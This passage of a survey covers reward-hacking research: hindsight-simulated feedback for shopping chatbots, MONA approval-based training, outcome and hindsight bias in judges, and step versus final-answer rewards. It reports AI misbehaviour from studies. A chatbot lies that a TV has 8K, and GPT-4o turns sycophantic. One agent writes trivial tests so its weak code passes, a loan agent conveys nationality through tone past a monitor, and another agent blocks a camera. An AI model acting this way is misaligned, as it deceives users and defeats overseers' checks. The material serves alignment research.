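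The two papers are about different kinds of reward hacking. A chatbot can earn an undeserved reward with a single answer that makes the evaluator expect too much. An agent that works in several steps can also use an early step to make the final result look better than it is.

### Why a chatbot gains from false expectations

Liang and colleagues start from the moment a conversation ends. The world is then in some state $s$, which includes facts such as whether a television has 8K resolution. The person has an internal state $z$, which covers what they now believe and intend. $EU(s,z)$ is their expected utility, meaning how well their own decisions will turn out for them on average. The foresight value and the hindsight value of the conversation are

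$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot|z)}\left[EU(s,z)\right],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\left[EU(s,z)\right]$$

The foresight and hindsight values differ only in where the state of the world comes from. The foresight value uses $b$, the person's own beliefs after the conversation, while the hindsight value uses $P^W$, the estimate from a world model, which is a system that simulates consequences.

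Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television. A set is worth 1 to them if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. The shopper thinks a cheap set has a 50% chance of having 8K, so buying it has a foresight value of 0. If the chatbot claims that the set has 8K and the shopper becomes 95% sure, the foresight value rises to $0.95-0.05=0.9$. But if the true chance is 10%, the hindsight value of the purchase is $0.1-0.9=-0.8$. Training on ratings from the end of the conversation would reward the false claim.

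*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, gives a real example of a model that pleased people in the moment. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful".

In RLHS, the world model doesn't take the conversation as input, so what the chatbot says can't directly make the predictions more optimistic. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even if the world model makes mistakes. However, the chatbot still influences what the shopper buys, so it could learn to recommend products that the world model overrates.

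They also prove a result about how much of the future an evaluator needs to see. If the evaluator sees $N$ steps of consequences, the unseen remainder can change the comparison between two conversations by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 without hindsight, about 3 after ten steps and about 0.05 after fifty. The result assumes people's choices follow the same kind of formula that Christiano and colleagues used for clips, so it doesn't cover the biases of real judges.

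### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that advise shoppers. Each shopper had one firm requirement and could buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot saw a table of the products' features, but the shopper had to ask about them. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a product that met the requirement scored the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid. In one case, two televisions had the required 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scored 1, and buying the more expensive one scored $1438/1860=0.77$.

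The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the shoppers and the consequences. For each task, it compared pairs of conversations to produce 10,000 preference pairs for training and 1,000 for validation. No human judgments went into the training data.

In one condition, the simulated shopper compared the conversations immediately. In the other, it first made a choice and learned something about the outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B.

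| Training method | When the simulated shopper judged | Average rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After simulated consequences | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After simulated consequences | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After consequences simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, shoppers gave almost perfect ratings, yet at least 71% of them must have bought something that failed their requirement, since no purchase can score below −1. In the television example, a chatbot trained with DPO on immediate feedback recommended a third set for $1,010 and said it had 8K, although the product table didn't give its resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the set for $1,438.

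Hindsight helps only with the consequences that evaluators see. Another shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. A shopper who learns that the racks are adjustable, but not that the cheaper model had them, has no reason to complain.

The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots based on Llama-3-8B and trained with DPO. Half talked to the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half to the one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the chatbot twice, before and after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers then decided whether to keep the product.

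| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned the outcome, so asking more people for immediate ratings would not have shown which was better. But the purchases were hypothetical, the researchers assigned the requirements, and whether a purchase was good depended on a single fact. The consequences of most real advice are harder to simulate.

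The experiment also can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of information. The product table existed before the conversation began, so an evaluator who could read it would have caught the false claim about the television without hindsight. Hindsight is harder to replace when nobody can look up the answer yet, as with advice about a career or an investment.

Hindsight training made the chatbots somewhat more truthful in general, although it covered only shopping. It improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses a true answer over a false one, while training on immediate feedback lowered it. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up information, accuracy in question answering was 57% before training, 58% after hindsight training and 50%, the same as guessing, after training on immediate feedback. On this test, hindsight training mainly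 avoided the decline seen with immediate feedback.

To check the simulated shoppers, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The simulated preference matched the majority's in all ten, and the simulated purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and simulated people can react to new information in unrealistic ways. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that language models playing students with a specific misconception tended to drop it and solve the problem from scratch as soon as they got feedback, even if the feedback addressed a different mistake. A simulated shopper might change its mind more readily than a person who doesn't want to admit to a bad purchase.

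*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) uses hindsight to make simulated users more realistic. A model writes a description of a user from a real conversation, and other models play that user in new conversations. Judges explain how the simulated behaviour differs from the real behaviour, and the first model uses their explanations to revise the description. This method addresses one weakness of RLHS, but the paper doesn't test whether better simulated users lead to better chatbots.

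### Approval without outcomes

MONA is a method for agents that work in several steps. Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy whose high return requires at least two steps. For example, an agent might write easy tests and then write poor code that passes them.

Whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent also counts later rewards, a MONA agent chooses its action $a$ at step $i$ to maximise only what it gets for that step:

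$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\left(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\right)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, a judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Like Knox and Stone's TAMER agents, a MONA agent is greedy and relies on someone else for foresight. The approval doesn't have to be quick. An overseer could commission a research project before approving a step, as long as the approval isn't based on the action's actual consequences.

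Suppose an overseer gives thorough tests a score of 1 and trivial tests 0.5, and this score counts a tenth as much as the score for the code, which is the share of tests it passes. The agent's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. An ordinary agent gets $0.1+0.6=0.70$ with thorough tests and $0.05+1=1.05$ with trivial tests, so it learns to write trivial tests even though the overseer dislikes them. A MONA agent gets 0.10 or 0.05 for writing the tests, and what happens afterwards doesn't affect how it learns to write them. Scoring each step is therefore not enough if training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps.

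Farquhar and colleagues state the general point as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it could increase the agent's reward. When choosing an action, an ordinary agent has a control incentive over the current and all later states and rewards. A MONA agent has one over the current state, immediate reward and approval, but not over anything later. The researchers prove this by tracing which rewards an action can influence. In ordinary training, there is a path from the action through each later state to a later reward that counts towards the choice, but in MONA those later rewards don't count.

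The theorem doesn't guarantee that the overseer's approval is trustworthy. A MONA agent still benefits if it convinces the overseer that a bad action is useful. It may also arrive at a multi-step hack by accident if each step looks good on its own.

Judging actions one at a time doesn't have to make an agent worse at long tasks. If the approval for each action equals the return the best possible policy would earn after that action, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the return a particular expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as that expert. Both proofs assume exact approval and perfect optimisation.

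### Tests, loans and a camera

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then the program itself. Another language model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The program's reward was the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for long code. The researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve much.

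After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was reward hacking. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both agents learned from the same scores. The only difference was that, under MONA, success at coding didn't reinforce the way the agent wrote its tests.

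The second experiment used invented loan applications. The agent rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had made the data biased, so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's nationality in every case but matched their finances in only 70%. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore earn at most

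$$0.7\times1+0.3\times(-1)=0.4$$

The MONA agent earned a reward of about 0.4. The ordinary agent earned more, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either agent's text. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its reward fell sharply, but the MONA agent's didn't.

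The experiment shows that reward for the final decision can produce a hidden code, but it doesn't show that the monitor caused the ordinary agent to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still used tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

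In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it saw a box go in. The agent could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for twice the reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released for agents trained with PPO. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and pushed both boxes in during 91.5% of attempts and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent blocked the camera and pushed both boxes in during 0.0% of attempts and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

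The camera experiment was favourable to MONA because the approval came from a policy that already knew to push in only one box. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to look more steps ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, they found a planning horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera. A longer horizon made the hack more likely, so developers have to weigh performance against safety when choosing the horizon.

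### When approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues then tested a way to produce approval automatically in the loan task. After the agent rewrote an application, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the rewriting. The MONA agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because it could influence the fixed model even though it couldn't coordinate with its own later decisions.

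They describe a range of ways to construct approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| Basis for approving an action | Main risk or limitation |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how well they could finish the task themselves | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent misses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand |
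| A better forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | The forecaster may approve a hack because it expects a high reward |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing the hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator can earn approval |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | The method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

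In RLHS, a simulated shopper acts on the advice, so the method is closest to having someone else finish the task in a simulator. Farquhar and colleagues cite the loan result as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail. For future superhuman systems, they recommend combining foresight feedback with other methods to guard against single-step hacks, such as tools that help people judge work they couldn't judge alone.

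The loan result doesn't show that every use of hindsight fails, because the approval in that experiment came from biased data in which a discriminatory decision counted as correct. In the shopping experiment, hindsight made the chatbots better because the outcome measure was sound and the chatbots could not change it. A television without 8K counted as a bad purchase whatever the chatbot had said about it.

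Heath tried to replace the ideal approval in the camera task with a learned one. One model predicted the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, another predicted the probability that it was part of a hack, and Heath used the difference as the approval. The best agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of attempts. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. It remains unclear whether longer training would produce a competent agent or bring back the hack.

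### Costs of giving up outcomes

Along with bad strategies, MONA gives up good ones that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues' example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. In Go, rejecting such moves would only make the program weaker, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the measure of success is unreliable, a surprising strategy with a high score could be either brilliant or a hack.

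MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the test-writing task, the agent could write ten good tests and then a program that recognises each test input and returns the stored answer, much like the cheats that Ghosh found. Developers have to make steps small enough for an overseer to judge, but a very capable agent might do a lot of damage in one small step.

Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually detect reward hacking and correct the reward. They recommend it when even rare disguised failures are unacceptable and the monitor may miss some. Suppose an agent that is supposed to make money writes code to send malicious emails, and a scanner catches the code. If developers penalize the agent in ordinary training whenever the scanner flags its code, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the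 scanner misses it. MONA training would not reward this unless the overseer considered the compression useful in itself.

### The shopper and the test-writing agent

The two methods do well on different tasks. If MONA used the shopper's own approval at the end of the conversation, it would not stop a chatbot from lying about a television. The lie takes only one step, and the shopper approves of it because they believe it. Hindsight works here because the shopper can see what they bought once the television arrives.

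Hindsight can make an evaluator's judgment worse when the agent writes its own tests. An evaluator who waits for the outcome sees that all ten tests passed and has even more reason to approve. The evaluator would need a different outcome, such as independent tests or complaints from users. MONA removes the agent's reason to make the tests easy, but in the experiment it didn't encourage thorough tests, because the overseer didn't check how well they covered the problem.

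The choice therefore depends on what the agent can corrupt. Hindsight suits tasks in which the agent can mislead the evaluator about the future but can't affect the measurement of the result. Foresight approval suits tasks in which the agent helps produce that measurement. Neither method is enough when the agent can do both. For example, an investment adviser that also writes the client's performance reports can promise too much in advance and hide the losses later, so the client would need reports from someone else.

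### What knowing the outcome does to human judges

RLHS assumes that people judge better once they know what happened. But when an outcome is partly luck, knowing it can make people worse at judging the decision that led to it.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had 20 students rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the man survived and −0.05 if he died, although the doctor had the same information either way. Across all the pairs of good and bad outcomes, success raised ratings by an average of 0.70 points. Seven of the last eight students said afterwards that outcomes shouldn't count, but those seven showed the bias too.

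The effect also appeared with simple gambles, where nobody could suspect that the decision maker knew more than they did. In one, a man gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people. Each person saw only one version of a case, so they couldn't stay consistent by repeating an earlier answer, as many students in the original experiment had. Success raised ratings by 0.77 to 1.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Among people who said outcomes shouldn't count, the difference was still 0.64.

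Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is a legitimate clue to how good a decision was when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. People reviewing an AI's work are often in this position. Luck also tends to average out in training, because an agent makes similar decisions many times and learns from all the ratings together.

Averaging ratings given after the outcome works badly when disasters are rare. Suppose an agent deletes old files without a backup, and this causes serious damage once in 100 attempts. If people who see the result give 5 points to each of the 99 harmless attempts and 1 point to the disaster, the average is 4.96. A slower agent that always makes a backup might get 4.9 every time, so training would favour the reckless agent, because the rating scale has no score low enough for the disaster. A person who judges before the outcome can object to the missing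 backup in all 100 attempts.

Outcome bias changes how good a decision seems even if everyone knows the odds, whereas hindsight bias changes what people think the odds were. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes experiments in which people read about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some people read only the description, while others also read that one of the outcomes had happened, which was often untrue.

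People who weren't told an outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts in the description people considered important. In a second experiment, people who had been told an outcome tried to answer as if they hadn't, but they still overestimated how likely it would have seemed without that knowledge.

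Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success was *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), which repeated the second experiment with 890 people. One failure was a preregistered study by Seda and colleagues (2025), who concluded that the original experiment has low replicability. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, the 2021 paper also found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations in a related experiment with 608 people. The evidence for outcome bias is more consistent, at least in these replications.

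If hindsight bias affects reviewers, it matters most when they assign blame to individual steps. A reviewer who knows that the billing agent's program still overcharges customers may see the weakened test at step 4 as an obvious warning and mark harmless earlier steps as suspicious. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the bias as a form of overconfidence in which people underestimate how much they still have to learn. Reviewers who think a failure was obvious may expect live observers to catch the next one.

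Simulation can partly correct both biases. The hindsight value is an average over possible consequences, so an evaluator could see several simulated outcomes of the same decision instead of the one that happened. For the missing backup, the simulated outcomes could include a disaster even if the real attempt went well, although a small random sample could easily miss a rare one. Developers can also ask for two judgments, one before the evaluator learns the outcome and one after, as Liang and colleagues did in their study with people. The first judgment is free of outcome and hindsight bias, and a consistent drop from the first to the second suggests that the AI is raising false expectations. In that study, the average rating fell by 1.09 points for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and hardly changed for the one trained with hindsight.

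## Judging each step or only the final result

Labeling each step takes more effort than marking only the final result, but it can show where the work went wrong and reveal when the model reached a right answer by luck. Most of the evidence on whether the extra effort is worthwhile comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

### Two records of the same attempt

In the notation of Jia and colleagues, process data have a reward $r_h$ after every action, while outcome data have only a total at the end:

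$$\mathcal D_O=\{(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H,R)\},\qquad R=\sum_{h=1}^{H}r_h$$

In practice, the outcome reward is rarely a sum of step rewards. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, use two common formulas for mathematics problems:

$$R_{\text{process}}=\frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{total steps}},\qquad R_{\text{outcome}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the final answer is right}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

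Suppose a baker makes 4 trays of 6 rolls, sells 9 rolls and divides the rest equally among 3 bags. A model has to work out how many rolls go into each bag. It writes 4 × 6 = 24, then 24 − 9 = 14, then 14 ÷ 3 = 5. The answer is right because the second mistake cancels the first.

| Labelling rule | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 − 9 = 14 | 14 ÷ 3 = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Shares a reward of 1 | Shares a reward of 1 | Shares a reward of 1 |
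| Uesato and colleagues | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Lightman and colleagues | Positive | Negative | No label |
| Palandye and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last rule compares each step with a reference solution. If a step only has to match the reference's result, the third step earns credit and the solution gets a reward of 2/3.

Real models make such mistakes too. Uesato and colleagues asked one how many face masks a man uses every 2 days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and gave the right answer, 12.

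### The first direct comparison

Uesato and colleagues trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. They measured how often its final answer was wrong (final-answer error) and how often a right answer contained at least one wrong step (reasoning error). Human raters checked the steps.

In the most outcome-based method, the model saw five worked examples and then wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer, then repeated these steps. In the most process-based method, the model learned to imitate solutions written by people. When tested, both models wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% for the outcome-based method and 22.3% for the process-based method, although the outcome-based method used only a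 human-written final answer of a few characters for each problem instead of a full solution.

The reasoning errors differed more. The table also includes models that used a reward model to choose among their solutions.

| Training | How the model chose its answer | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
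| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Outcome reward model only | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then right answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Uesato and colleagues contrast a reasoning error rate of 12.4% for the best model trained directly on final answers with 3.8% for their best process-based model. But the first model was the best only among those that had not first imitated human solutions. A model that had done so and then trained on right answers had an error rate of 3.7%. Human demonstrations of good steps may therefore explain much of the gap, and human judgments of the model's steps may add little. The raters also often disagreed. The 12.4% is the average of two rates, 2.1% for mistakes that both raters saw and 22.8% for mistakes that at least one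 saw.

A surprising finding explains the fourth row of the table. The outcome reward model learned only from whether each solution's final answer was right, yet its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with labels based on the final answer only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer and comparing it with the solution's. Training with this reward model therefore worked partly like training on step labels. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other fields, bad behaviour can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

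### 800,000 step labels

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a stronger model based on GPT-4, and far more human feedback. Their labelers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. Before starting, each labeler had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 trial questions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

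The researchers trained a reward model to predict the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score a whole solution. A single doubtful step can therefore greatly lower the score of a long solution. Ten steps with a probability of 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested reward models by best-of-N selection. A fixed model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one with the highest score, and a program checks its answer. With the step reward model, 78.2% of the selected solutions were right. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. The step model's lead over both grew with N. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the most common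 answer 61.3%. In physics, chemistry and calculus, the outcome model did worse than the most common answer.

These two reward models had learned from different solutions. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger and contained ordinary solutions, while the step model's consisted mainly of convincing solutions with wrong answers. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained small reward models on identical solutions, with the large step model in place of human labelers. They supplied three kinds of label:

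- The large model's verdict on each step, up to the first mistake.
- The large model's verdict on the solution as a whole.
- A check of the final answer.

Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, and the large model's overall verdict gave better results than the answer check. The size of process supervision's advantage depends on which of the other two methods counts as outcome supervision. The answer check accepts solutions like the baker's, so part of the gap between it and step labels comes from these false positives. The overall verdict rejects such solutions, so the remaining gap shows the value of knowing where the mistake is. Lightman and colleagues prefer the comparison with the overall verdict because they think their dataset overstates the problem of false positives, but they invite readers to decide for themselves. The comparison with the answer check is more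 relevant to a developer who has only an answer checker.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the benefit to credit assignment. Most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake somewhere, so labeling a whole solution wrong adds little information. They attribute the difference from Uesato and colleagues' results to scale, since in their own data a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels. But they used the reward models only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so their experiments don't show whether a step reward model remains reliable when a policy learns to exploit it.

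### How much information a total contains

Jia and colleagues argue that outcome data contain more information about individual steps than they seem to. Suppose a robot chooses a route and then a gear. If the left route in high gear earns 0.9 in total and the right route in high gear earns 0.5, the left route is worth 0.4 more, even though nobody rated the routes separately.

Their method looks for step rewards $\hat r$ whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible:

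$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{(\tau,R)\in\mathcal D_O}\bigl(r(\tau)-R\bigr)^2$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the set of reward functions under consideration and $r(\tau)$ is the sum of the step rewards in trajectory $\tau$. Developers can then fill in the missing step rewards and use any training method designed for process data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in estimating how well a policy $\pi$ performs is, up to a constant factor, no more than

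$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded attempts. The coverage coefficient, $C$, is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes any action in any state more often than the policy that produced the data.

The step rewards could still contain errors that cancel, for example if $\hat r$ overrated step 3 and underrated step 4. But many attempts reach the same state from different beginnings, and a single error after that state can't cancel different errors before it. The proof uses this to show that, in states the data cover well, the remaining errors nearly cancel for new policies too.

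$C$ measures the coverage of single actions instead of whole attempts, and the difference can be large. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices each, the state doesn't depend on earlier choices, and the data come from random choices. A policy that always picks the first option takes each of its actions twice as often as the data did, so $C=2$. But it produces its full sequence of choices $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as often. Researchers had expected outcome supervision to depend on the second number.

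The theorem therefore shows that learning from outcome data is statistically no harder than learning from process data, up to polynomial factors in the task's length $H$. These factors can still be large. The bound on the number of attempts grows with $H^3$, so doubling the length may require eight times as many attempts for the same accuracy.

The theorem is about the number of attempts, but a developer who uses human labelers also has to consider their hours. If a program can check the answers, millions of outcome labels may cost less than a few thousand step labels. Without an answer key, a person has to check a whole solution to confirm that it is right, and will usually find the first mistake if it is wrong. Lightman and colleagues point out that the two kinds of label then take about the same work. Recording only whether the solution is right would lose the location of the mistake.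 The theorem doesn't guarantee that 1,000 right-or-wrong labels would be as useful as 1,000 solutions with the mistakes marked.

It also assumes that the recorded total matches the rewards the developers care about, so outcome data can replace step data only when both measure the same thing. An answer check gives the baker's solution a reward of 1 despite the false subtraction, and more data of the same kind would never reveal the error. In the billing example, the method would credit the agent for weakening the test.

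The guarantee is even weaker for language models. If the state is all the text so far, only one sequence of actions leads to each state, and Jia and colleagues note that the coverage of single actions then amounts to the coverage of whole texts. The coefficient $C$ can therefore become very large. Process supervision has this problem too, so it doesn't favour either kind of data.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theory to agents that collect their own data while learning. They found a similar near-equivalence when coverage is good, but fitting the step rewards first and then exploring can leave the agent stuck collecting data that teaches it nothing new. Their algorithm therefore estimates rewards and future returns together. They also constructed two-step problems in which outcome supervision is far worse. If the reward depends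 on $d$ features, the number of attempts needed grows roughly with $d^2$ for an agent that sees step rewards, but exponentially with $d$ for an agent that sees only totals. In these problems, the individual rewards have a simple structure that is hidden when they are added together.

### Reasoning models trained on checkable answers

Outcome supervision can greatly improve a model's reasoning when a program checks the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through rewards for correct answers and for following a set format. Nobody judged its reasoning steps. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it learned to check its work and try other approaches.

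The training method, GRPO, has the model write 16 answers to each question and compares the reward of each, $r_i$, with the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If four answers are right and the format rewards are equal, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. That number applies to everything the model wrote in the answer. The baker's false subtraction would get +1.73 this time, but false subtractions usually lead to wrong answers, so training still discourages them over many attempts.

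DeepSeek had also tried step reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, the policy learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more computing power. The company added that its failures don't prove the approach can't work.

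Final-answer rewards also left the reasoning hard to read, with English and Chinese mixed in the same answer. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, even though tests showed it slightly reduced performance. Checking final answers could not have supplied this reward, because it depended on how the model wrote its reasoning.

Proofs are harder to train on because there is often no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs. They had mathematicians score proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed), and trained a verifier to predict the scores. The verifier then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. Each proof gets only one score, as in outcome supervision, but the score depends on how complete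 and rigorous the reasoning is. The number of labels an attempt gets therefore doesn't determine what the labels assess.

The verifier had the same weakness as the models it was meant to correct, because training would reward it for giving a flawed proof the right score even if it had invented the flaws. The researchers added a second verifier that checked whether the reported flaws were real, which raised the average quality rating of the first verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96. In the last two rounds of training, the verifiers labelled new proofs without human help. The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

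### Mixing the two rewards

For small models, step rewards can still improve final answers. Palandye and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on school mathematics using a mixture of their two rewards:

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{process}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{outcome}}$$

| Weight of the step reward ($\lambda$) | Right answers | Valid reasoning, in 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 40% |
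| 0.1 | 49.3% | Not reported |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 22% |

The model trained only on step rewards gave the most right answers but had the least valid reasoning, although the paper's abstract claims the opposite about its steps. A likely reason is that the reward depended on matching calculations, not on whether they formed a coherent argument. The model wrote long, repetitive and contradictory solutions despite a penalty for excessive length. The percentages for valid reasoning are rough because they come from only 45 questions, but they show that rewarding each step doesn't guarantee sound reasoning as a whole.

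A small step reward lowered accuracy here but helped in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026). In that study, training on outcomes alone left a model worse at abductive reasoning (inferring an explanation from observations) than it was before training. Giving a weight of 0.2 to a reward for matching the reference reasoning restored its performance. The best mix of step and outcome rewards evidently depends on the task and on how the step reward is calculated.

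### Step labels without human labelers

Developers can also derive step labels from outcomes. In the Monte Carlo method, a model continues from a given step many times, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. This is a form of hindsight feedback with simulated consequences. But it measures whether the model can still succeed, not whether the step is correct. After the false subtraction, a good model might notice and fix the mistake in most continuations, so the step would get a high score.

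Even when scores of this kind are accurate, a policy trained to maximise their sum can learn a worse method. Suppose a model can choose an easy method that always earns 0.6, or a hard method that earns 1 if the model picks the right one of ten next steps and 0 otherwise. A model that picks at random earns 0.1 on average with the hard method. If the score for each step is the expected return after it, the two steps of the easy method add up to $0.6+0.6=1.2$, while those of the hard method, done correctly, add up to $0.1+1=1.1$. The policy would learn the easy method, although the hard one can earn more.

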